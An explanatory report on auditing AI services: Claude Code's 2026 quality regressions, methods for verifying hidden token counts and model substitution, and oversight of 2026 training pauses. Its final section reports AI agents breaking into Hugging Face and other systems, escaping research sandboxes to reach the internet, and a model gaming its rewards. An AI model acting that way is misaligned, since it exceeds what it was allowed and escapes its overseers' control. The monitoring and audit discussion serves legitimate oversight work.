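AI companies have offered two kinds of control over how long a model reasons, according to FutureSearch. One is a limit on reasoning tokens. The other is an effort level, such as low, medium or high, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer.

Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The level raises or lowers the model's baseline effort, which the model still adjusts to the problem. At low effort, it may skip reasoning on an easy question but still think about a hard one. It also makes fewer tool calls, so a programming assistant might read fewer files before it changes one. Developers can set a hard limit on total output, but that limit doesn't guarantee a minimum.

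Nobody can calculate the share of specified effort that was delivered for a single request, because the effort setting doesn't specify a number of tokens to divide by. If a model at high effort reasons for only 300 tokens, the question may have been easy. A customer has to compare averages over many similar requests. Even on average, more effort does not always mean a bigger bill, as ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.

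The levels also don't mean the same thing on every model. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and advises developers to retest their settings when they switch.

### Three changes in seven weeks

| Change | Period | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April (22 April for Pro and Max subscribers) | A new specification that users had not chosen |
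| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | A defect in delivery |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | An instruction with a side effect |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran it at high effort. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium effort was much faster on most tasks in internal tests and only slightly less capable, so the company made it the default.

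Anthropic announced the change in a message inside the product and in the release notes. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces the notes, which describe medium as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

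Claude Code did what its new setting specified, so measuring delivery against that setting would have shown no gap. A gap appears only against the old default, which someone who subscribed in February could reasonably have expected to keep.

The reversal also took longer than Anthropic's postmortem suggests. Anthropic's *Changelog* shows that the default returned to high effort on 7 April for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using a cloud platform or an API key, which lets developers' own programs use the model. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it back in version 2.1.117, which ClaudeKit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates to 22 April. The lower default therefore lasted 34 days for Team subscribers and 49 for Max subscribers. The postmortem gives only the 7 April date and describes all three problems as resolved by 20 April.

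Anthropic introduced the deletion of reasoning to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each change. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. If a user was away for more than an hour, the cache expired and the whole conversation had to be processed again. Anthropic decided to shorten the conversation at that point by removing old reasoning once.

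Because of a bug, Claude Code removed the model's earlier reasoning again on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, Claude Code removed even the reasoning for the current step. The model continued with less and less record of why it was doing the work, and became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also made each request miss the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some people, who had already used part of their allowance on reasoning the model could no longer consult, reached their usage limits early.

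The instruction to be brief was meant for Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. It set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no loss in performance. After complaints, staff ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the system prompt, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. Among many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, but a drop in both models makes that less likely. The instruction limited only the text users saw, and the effort setting stayed the same.

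### Why the complaints were hard to read

Two people using the same product could have had different experiences. On 12 April, a Team subscriber with default settings had high effort again, while a Max subscriber was still on medium. In late March, someone who worked without long breaks did not encounter the bug, but a colleague who returned from a long lunch might have been affected by it for the rest of the afternoon. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first found the reports hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback.

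Stella Laurenzo, AMD's director of AI, published much more detailed evidence from logs of more than 6,800 sessions, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. Her team had a script that flagged when the model gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. It flagged no cases before 8 March and then about ten a day until the end of the month. The average number of files the model read before making an edit also fell from 6.6 to 2, as Claw Times reported, citing The Register. The timing and the drop in file reading both fit a lower effort setting, but the logs come from one team, whose own work may have changed too.

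Laurenzo also estimated that the model's thinking depth had fallen 67% since February, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code "Flops" After Update, Thinking Depth Plummets 67%* (2026). The lower default can't explain any fall before March. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny, replied that a setting dated 12 February hid the reasoning from the interface but did not reduce it. Users could not check this by reading the reasoning, because it was hidden.

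Wallstreetcn reported on 7 April that some users still had problems after raising the effort level themselves. The bug may explain part of this, because in affected sessions Claude Code would still delete the additional reasoning that a higher level produced. By then the complaints had damaged trust, and some customers told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

Anthropic's own checks failed for different reasons. The company had measured the drawbacks of medium effort before introducing it and had judged them acceptable. The tests of the brevity instruction were too narrow. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product all failed to catch the bug, partly because it appeared only after an hour's pause. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the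 other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic says in the postmortem that the API "was not impacted" and that it never intentionally degrades its models. Outsiders can check some of the surrounding facts, because Claude Code runs on the user's computer and the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers contain the effort level, the system prompt and the instruction to clear old reasoning. Since 4 April, users have been able to see how often their requests hit the cache, and since 16 April they have been able to log complete requests and responses.

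The release notes are less useful. The 10 April notes list dozens of fixes, but none matches the deleted reasoning, and the brevity instruction doesn't appear in the 16 April notes.

A developer who ran the same tasks through the API every day could partly test the claim that the API was unaffected. That claim doesn't cover people who paid through an API key but worked in Claude Code, because they had the medium default until 7 April. Request logs don't show what the servers did with the requests, so audits of hidden tokens and substituted models need other methods.

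Logs cannot show what Anthropic intended. The company knowingly chose a slightly less capable setting, but it announced the change, and anyone could undo it. Its statement is therefore fair as a description of the models but less fair as a description of the product, since customers who never opened the settings got less reasoning for the same price.

### The faults of 2025

Anthropic had published a similar account seven months earlier. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults from August and September of that year, all of them defects in delivery:

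- From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long texts.
- From 25 August, a faulty configuration sometimes produced stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code.
- Also from 25 August, an update exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

Anthropic published percentages only for the misdirected requests. At first these made up 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud platform, the share never exceeded 0.18%.

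About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misdirected message, which can happen even when only a small share of requests is misdirected. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 44 independent requests would have a 30% chance of at least one being misdirected. The actual requests were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

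Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that serve customers.

In April 2026, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems. A test of the servers could easily miss a fault in Claude Code itself, so this doesn't show that Anthropic broke its promise. But the 2026 postmortem doesn't report what the continuous tests found. It also doesn't give the share of users or sessions affected, so readers know less about the scale of these problems than they did about those in 2025.

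### Signals that would have found the faults sooner

Logging the settings would have been the quickest way to find the changes. A program that compared each day's effort level and system prompt with the previous day's would have detected both the lower default and the brevity instruction on their first day. It could also have found the bug by checking that Claude Code cleared old reasoning only once after a pause. However, such a log doesn't show how much a change matters.

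Reasoning tokens per request are a noisier signal, but ordinary work produces a lot of data. Suppose a team's requests average 2,000 reasoning tokens with a standard deviation of 4,000. The team needs about 1,570 requests from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall. A busy team could collect those within days, though harder or easier work would also move the average. A sudden fall in cache hits would have been a much better clue to the bug than token counts, because the model still produced its reasoning before Claude Code deleted it.

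Another option is to run a fixed set of tasks on the public product every day. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes how MarginLab, which is not affiliated with the AI companies, does this with 50 programming tasks a day on the latest release. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a one-day change in the success rate has to be about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. Over 1,400 tasks, a change of 2.3 points is enough.

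The number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop is roughly

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *p* is the usual success rate and *d* is the size of the drop. This assumes that earlier tests have already established *p* precisely. With *p* at 50%, the results are:

| Drop in success rate | Runs needed | Days at 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 87 | 2 |
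| 10 points | 196 | 4 |
| 5 points | 784 | 16 |
| 3 points | about 2,180 | 44 |

Repeating the same tasks can reduce these numbers, because task difficulty no longer varies. If a model always solved or always failed 70% of the tasks, and had an even chance on the rest, detecting a 3-point drop would take about 650 runs, or 13 days of a daily 50-task test. The brevity instruction lasted only four days, so this test would probably have missed it if it lowered scores by three points. Testing every day also causes false alarms, about one every 20 days at the usual 5% threshold.

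More runs would not have revealed the bug unless the test left sessions idle for over an hour. The test would also need to use the default settings, because a tester who always requested high effort would not notice a lower default.

Anthropic has promised fixes for several of these weaknesses. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Those evaluations would probably have caught the brevity instruction. It will test changes that might reduce the model's intelligence for longer and release them gradually. More staff will use the exact public version, and Anthropic will give its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic repeated the review of the faulty change with that extra context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

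Anthropic has also opened an account on X to explain product decisions, but it didn't promise to publish its evaluation results or a complete record of changes to settings and prompts. It says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems.

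## Checking what a paid model service delivers

Request logs like Claude Code's don't show what happens on the provider's servers. A customer who pays by the token therefore has to trust the provider's count of reasoning tokens, which are billed but never shown, and has to trust that the provider didn't substitute a smaller or compressed model under the same name.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes problems of quantity and quality in paid model services. A provider could report more tokens, or more calls to models and tools, than it used (quantity), or use a cheaper model or tool than it advertised (quality). The paper describes what providers have a motive to do, but reports no case of a provider doing it.

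The two problems multiply. In the terms used here, the share delivered is roughly

(tokens used / tokens billed) × (cost per token of the model used / cost per token of the model named).

If a provider bills for 1,200 tokens but generates only 1,000, using a model that costs half as much to run as the one specified, the share delivered is 0.83 × 0.5, or 42%. Running cost is only a proxy for quality, since a cheaper model may answer an easy question just as well.

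Hidden reasoning tokens make up most of the output bill. When Sun and colleagues tested four OpenAI reasoning models in 2025, the models wrote between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for each token of the answer. Even at the lowest ratio, the customer can't see 96% of the output. Providers have reason to hide these tokens, since competitors could use them to train their own models and attackers could use them to get around safeguards. The customer receives a count of the hidden tokens but can't tell from the count alone whether it is accurate.

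### Counting hidden tokens with a hash tree

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, proposes a way for an outside auditor to check the count without reading the reasoning. The method uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text.

The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. It computes an embedding for each token and each block, using an embedding model the auditor has chosen, and joins each token's embedding to its block's embedding to make a fingerprint of the token. It hashes every fingerprint, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single hash is left. The auditor receives only this last hash, the root of the hash tree, which commits the provider to all the fingerprints.

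A customer who doubts a bill can ask for an audit. By default, the audit starts with 30% of the blocks and 10% of the tokens in each. For each chosen token, the provider hands over the fingerprint and the hashes that connect it to the root. If the auditor can recompute the root from these, the token was in the tree when the provider committed to it. A provider that billed 8,000 tokens but put only 6,000 in the tree would have no fingerprints in the tree for a quarter of the billed positions. By the sampling formula given earlier, checking ten positions chosen at random from all 8,000 would expose the shortfall 94% of the time.

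The provider could fill the missing positions with junk, so CoIn adds two small neural networks. One estimates whether the sampled tokens belong in their block, and the other whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the scores are too low, the auditor checks more blocks. If the blocks run out before the audit passes, the auditor flags the bill, and the customer can ask the provider to reveal the reasoning.

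The researchers tested CoIn on reasoning from the open model DeepSeek-R1, to which they had added fake tokens in several ways. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the padded responses when there were three fake tokens for every real one, which would make the reasoning bill four times what it should be. When 10% of the tokens were fake, it detected 40.1% of the padded responses. They argue that a provider has less reason to cheat by such small amounts, but 10% of a large company's revenue is still a lot of money.

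Repeated audits would help detect small amounts of padding. If CoIn wrongly flagged 15% of honest responses, about 20 audits would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a provider that padded every response by 10% from an honest one.

A false alarm may force an honest provider to disclose reasoning it had good grounds to hide. In the tests, the network that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning includes steps that contribute nothing to the answer. Even an audit without a false alarm reveals a little. The researchers tried to reconstruct the reasoning from what an audit exposes, and recovered the general meaning but not the wording.

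### Predicting how long the reasoning should be

CoIn needs the provider's help in every audit. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, designed a method called PALACE that needs it only once. The provider releases a sample of prompts with the model's reasoning and answers. The auditor uses the sample to train a small language model to estimate the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer alone. The training is reinforcement learning with the reward

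max(0, 1 − |predicted length − true length| / true length),

so a perfect estimate earns 1 and an estimate that is 40% off earns 0.6.

To audit a bill, the auditor first uses a classifier to sort the prompt by subject and select a version of the model trained on that subject. The auditor flags the response if that version's estimate differs from the billed count by more than a set tolerance. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter version.

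| Subject | Estimates within 33% of the true length | Average error per response | Error in the total for all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88% | 18% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 36% | 7% |
| Programming | 58% | 48% | 8% |
| Medicine | 60% | 34% | 17% |

The result for general questions is less impressive than it looks, because a much simpler network given only the lengths of the prompt and answer got 68% of them right.

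PALACE is not accurate enough to justify disputing the charge for a single response. With a tolerance of 33%, it would flag about two in five correctly billed responses to programming questions. It is more useful for checking a monthly total, because errors partly cancel over many responses. A monthly check would probably reveal padding of 30%, but padding of 5% would be hard to distinguish from PALACE's error in any of the four subjects.

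The method also assumes that the released sample is genuine and typical of what customers get. Wang and colleagues tested it on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained to imitate R1, so neither PALACE nor CoIn has produced evidence about any company's actual bills. Other researchers are working on audits that need no access to the provider's systems, as in *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026).

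### Why per-token prices reward overcounting

A token count can be wrong even when the customer sees all of the text, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

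Competition can strengthen this incentive. A dishonest provider could advertise a price per token 20% below a rival's and report 25% more tokens. It would earn the same amount per answer and attract more customers.

If providers published the probability that the model gave each token, the crudest overcounting would be obvious, because a model would almost never write "Damascus" in four pieces. But Artola Velasco and colleagues found that providers would still have an incentive to overcharge. In their experiments with a small Llama model, set to choose its words more randomly than usual, a provider could still have overcharged by 0.3% to 11% without reporting an implausible token, depending on how strictly the service excluded unlikely tokens.

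They propose charging by the character instead. They prove that if the price of an answer is the sum of its tokens' prices, the only way to ensure a provider gains nothing by misreporting the split is to price each token as the sum of fixed prices for its characters. A provider could convert its prices by multiplying the price per token by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and an average of 0.25 tokens per character, the new price would be $2.50 per million characters, and "Damascus" would cost the same however the provider split it.

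The provider's costs would still depend on tokens, so it would lose money on some answers. In a test with the same Llama model, 92–94% of answers remained profitable. The unprofitable ones had few characters per token, as answers in languages other than English often do.

Charging by the character would not stop a provider from making its model wordier, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. It would also do little about hidden reasoning, because customers can't count characters they can't see.

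Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that the risk of breaking a contract and ruining their reputation may not deter providers from overcounting. They say that companies in other industries have taken such risks when the incentives were strong, as carmakers did when they falsified emissions data, and that many small AI providers have little reputation to lose. This is a good argument for checking bills, but it isn't evidence that any AI provider has falsified one.

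### Comparing a service with a reference model

A provider could save money by answering with a smaller model than the one the customer paid for, or with a compressed copy of that model. The usual form of compression is *quantization*, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. The compressed model needs less memory and often runs faster, and its answers are usually almost as good.

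Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried out the main ways for a customer to detect such a substitution. One is a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and measures how alike any two answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes

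average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the reference answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If the same model wrote both sets, the result should be close to zero. To find out whether a larger value could be due to chance, the customer shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets give a value at least as large as the original.

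Cai and colleagues ran the test with 25 prompts, answers of up to 50 tokens and a 5% false alarm rate. With smaller models, it detected 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is no better than chance. It worked better with larger models, but detection fell to about the level of chance if a provider used the compressed copy for only a fifth of requests. Longer answers and more prompts would make the test more sensitive, at a higher cost to the customer.

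Companies that host the same model use different software, and Cai and colleagues note that this can produce large differences even between a reference copy and a reputable host. More data would make a test more sensitive to these differences too, so it would not solve the problem of false alarms on honest services.

The other methods they examined have weaknesses of their own.

| Method | What the customer needs | What it misses |
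|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | Many sample answers from each candidate model | Compression: about 50% correct, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | Nothing | Size and compression; the provider can also instruct the model to give another name |
| Compare benchmark scores | Known scores for the model | Most compression; the provider can recognise benchmark questions and send them to the right model |
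| Compare the probabilities of tokens | Probabilities from the provider and a trusted copy of the model | Substitution that the provider hides from likely audits |

The classifier is much better at detecting cruder substitutions. In earlier work, the same set-up distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time.

Compression may change benchmark scores very little. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and an 8-bit version scored 77.84%. By the formula used earlier for daily tests of Claude Code, a customer would need over 120,000 answers for an 80% chance of detecting such a drop. Even a substitution this hard to notice can matter, because the customer may be paying for a more expensive model and a small average difference can hide a larger one on particular tasks.

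Token probabilities are the strongest evidence a customer can get from software alone, because even compression changes them. But in March 2025 some large providers, including Anthropic, did not offer them. Customers of a closed model also have no copy of their own to compare with, but they can compare a reseller with the developer's own service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) sets out to do this for 16 models from ten families, and its test can also estimate what share of requests a reseller sends to a different model. If the developer quietly changed the model, however, its own service would no longer be a valid reference.

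### Measured differences between hosts

Customers of open models have better evidence, because many companies host the same model and anyone can run a copy. Moonshot AI, which developed the open model Kimi K2, compared other companies' versions with its own reference. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity on rough statistics about how the model used tools.

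Customers of those hosts were getting a noticeably different product under the same name, but the figures don't show why. A host might have compressed the model to save money, or its software might have had a bug. Anthropic's 2025 faults show that a provider can unintentionally serve a degraded model for weeks.

A failure to match the reference exactly is not a sign of cheating. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to their own copies of two open models and to several hosts of the same models, all set to choose the most likely token each time. No host's output exactly matched the local copy's.

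### Recomputing the answers

A useful check therefore has to tolerate the rounding differences that also complicate re-runs of training. In one experiment cited by Karvonen and colleagues, a Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off and produced 80 different answers. A rounding difference can change one token, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

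Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids this by checking the provider's answer one token at a time. A model gives every possible next token a score. In most current software, the computer then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value from which anyone can generate them again. A verifier who knows the seed runs the prompt and the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same random numbers, and sees which token it would have picked at each position. The difference at that position is

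δ = total for the verifier's token − total for the provider's token,

which is zero if both picked the same one.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.20 for "cat" and 5.19 for "dog", and the provider's answer has "dog". Then δ is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If "dog" had a total of 3.10, δ would be 2.10, and a different model or setting would be a much more likely explanation. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the range for machines that run the specified model and settings.

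In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit compression from honest service almost perfectly. The provider does no extra work, and checking an answer is often several times faster than writing it because the verifier can process the whole answer at once. Smaller changes were harder to find. With one Qwen model, the method had trouble detecting a slight increase in randomness when the honest machines included two types of GPU.

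Recomputation is also better for detecting occasional substitution, because the verifier can judge each answer separately. If a provider used a compressed model for 1% of requests, comparing all its answers with a reference set would almost certainly not reveal the substitution. A random sample of 299 answers would very likely include at least one from the compressed model. The answers would need to be long enough for a reliable verdict, and the verifier would have to follow up each suspicious one, since some would be false alarms.

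Customers can already check open models by recomputing their outputs with randomness switched off, because they then don't need the seed. *VeriLLM* (2025) applies recomputation to networks in which many independent computers serve a model, with each verifier recomputing one segment. The developer of a closed model would have to give a copy of it to a verifier the developer trusts.

Checking would be simpler if honest runs always gave identical results. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two widely used programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted a method that fixes the order of calculations. This method is slower on GPUs, so *LLM-42* proposes generating text normally, checking it afterwards with a fixed order of calculations, and going back whenever the results differ.

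Verifiers also need to be sure of their reference copy. Many people use compressed files that someone else made from the original model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that an outsider can check such a file by repeating the compression and comparing hashes, but only if the process always produces the same file. In September 2026, llama.cpp, a popular program for compressing and running models, did not do this by default, although one compiler setting made it do so on the platforms tested.

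### Evidence that the provider does not control

The main objection to auditing token counts is that audits can fail when the audited provider supplies the evidence. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in three audits, including CoIn and PALACE. It recommends tying the count to something the provider can't alter, and lists third-party re-execution, trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs as options.

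Re-execution could check quantity and quality together. A third party with the model, the seed and the hidden reasoning could check the reasoning tokens in the same way as the answer. This would expose most tokens the provider had inserted, because the model would rarely have picked the same ones. As with re-running training, the obstacle is that the third party would need access to the provider's secrets.

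Trusted hardware, the confidential computing described earlier, requires less disclosure. The chip signs a statement of which program and model it ran. If that program counts the tokens, the count is as reliable as the hardware. Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model on one H100. Protection reduced the number of tokens per second by 15% for a single request but by less than 3% for 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial service operates. With 64 requests, the first token took 79 milliseconds to arrive instead of 68. Customers would have to trust the chipmaker instead of the provider, and someone would have to publish the hashes of the approved software and model.

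Cryptographic proofs would remove even the need to trust the chipmaker, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to generate a proof for a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about two months.

Bills are even harder to check when an AI agent makes many calls through an intermediary, because the total can be wrong even if every receipt is genuine. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* that a bill might count one receipt twice and leave out another. Their system, TokenProv, links each charge to a specific call through a record signed by the provider. To keep the service fast, the provider can back the record with trusted hardware, or commit to the data in advance and produce a proof only if audited. With signed receipts, the service ran at 94–107%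 of its normal speed, and each request needed 54–66 milliseconds of extra processing.

Sun and colleagues point out that a provider could secretly instruct its model to think in as many steps as possible, which would inflate the bill even if every token were counted correctly. The model would produce every token on the bill, and re-execution would confirm them unless the verifier also checked the hidden instructions. Trusted hardware could include those instructions in its signed statement, but someone would still have to decide how much reasoning the task needed.

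## The training pauses of 2026 and the outside checks promised

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had paused part of their training and testing after their models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Both companies also announced that they were putting more resources into safety, and later pledged to let outside evaluators work inside them. Checking that work has stopped is different from auditing a paid model service, where the customer wants proof that work took place.

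During a pause, the specified amount of some kind of work is zero. To check a pause, an outsider needs a definition of the forbidden work, the dates, and some way to see what the chips were used for.

### What stopped and what continued

| Company | What it paused | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | From about 20 July; lifted one workload at a time |
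| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks between 20 July and 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August; no start date given |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Over by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | "Several weeks"; some still paused on 31 August |

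The first three rows come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. That announcement names RL and workloads that use tools, but not pretraining. Smaller-scale training continued while the largest run was paused. OpenAI also held back a "significant number" of workloads involving its model Astra until they met new security rules, but did not say how many.

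Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the same pauses a little differently. It reports a two-week pause of "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)", which may not cover all RL on models intended for deployment. The largest run was described as "planned" in August, but in September OpenAI said it had "restarted" it. A company gives up less by postponing a run than by interrupting it, because it can schedule other work for the chips. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

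Anthropic gave even fewer dates. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), most of its RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were waiting for a manual review or a better *classifier*, a program that flags attempts to escape the test environment. Anthropic didn't say what share of its environments it had paused. OpenAI's 21 July disclosure prompted Anthropic's investigation, so any pause resulting from that investigation had lasted at most six weeks when Anthropic published.

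In April, Anthropic had frozen all changes to its production RL environments for about a month after finding that some runs had accidentally trained on chains of thought and that it was creating environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Because this was a pause in editing, a count of GPU-hours might have shown nothing unusual. In February, Anthropic had also discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, so the training done with those GPU-hours didn't end up in the model.

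A company can also complete a pause without delaying its release. If it plans a 60-day run on 10,000 chips and starts 14 days late, it can still finish on the original date by using about 13,000 chips for the remaining 46 days, provided that training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips. An auditor who confirms the 14-day pause therefore hasn't established that it delayed the release.

### What outsiders could see

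Outsiders' evidence for the August pauses came from OpenAI's posts and what its staff told them. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki briefed reporters on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Earlier that month, a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This confirmation is useful evidence that the plan existed, since misleading a government is riskier than misleading the public, but it doesn't show which jobs ran on OpenAI's chips.

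Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the pauses a substantial step forward "even without a way to verify the impact". He also thought a sceptic could reasonably expect the pauses to involve little more than OpenAI would have had to do anyway. A company whose models are attacking its own infrastructure has good commercial reasons to stop and repair it.

Two outside researchers, one each from METR and Redwood Research, worked with OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Any two-week pause between 20 July and 18 August must have overlapped with that review by at least a week. But the researchers were there to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, not to confirm the pause. With access to the job logs, they could probably have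 partly confirmed the pause as well.

The September pause shows why the end date matters. After a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, but disclosed this only on 23 October. An outsider who assumed that the pause lasted until the disclosure would have counted 33 days.

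OpenAI said that during the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had found no internet route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

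Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. On her view, a checker should look at the conditions for restarting and the test results. That seems right for a pause meant to repair something. But a company that sets its own conditions can relax them, so a checker would need to see them before work restarts.

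Confirming that the forbidden work had stopped would require compute accounting, which was hard because the pauses were narrow. The same chips could lawfully run small experiments, safety tests or pretraining during the halt. Power readings alone would hardly distinguish those from the forbidden runs, so a checker would need the job logs, the dates on saved copies of the models, and probably a sample of the work itself.

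### Promised increases without a baseline

Both companies also described extra effort. OpenAI estimated in its August announcement that monitoring used compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where *inference* means running a model rather than adjusting its parameters. The percentage applies only to monitored inference, although some accounts suggested it applied to all compute. If monitored inference made up 30% of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add 6% to the total. OpenAI didn't publish the real proportion, and said the figure for monitoring varied a lot between workloads.

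Eight days later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promised "significantly more compute resources" for monitoring chains of thought. OpenAI did not say how much compute it had used for this before, so nobody outside can calculate the increase. In an interview Mowshowitz quotes, Altman likewise said that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring.

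The July pilot provides the closest thing to a baseline. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, the researchers estimated that 75–94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. Extending the same monitoring to all of that traffic would raise its cost by 6–33%. A much larger increase would have to come from closer scrutiny or from monitoring other workloads, such as training runs. The estimate measures only coverage, and OpenAI could spend very different amounts of compute on the same coverage.

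Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported this alongside the company's response to the summer's incidents, but Fortune (2026) noted that the moves began in April. They were temporary, and by early summer most of the reassigned teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. Many of the 150 may therefore have been back in their usual jobs before the July incidents became public.

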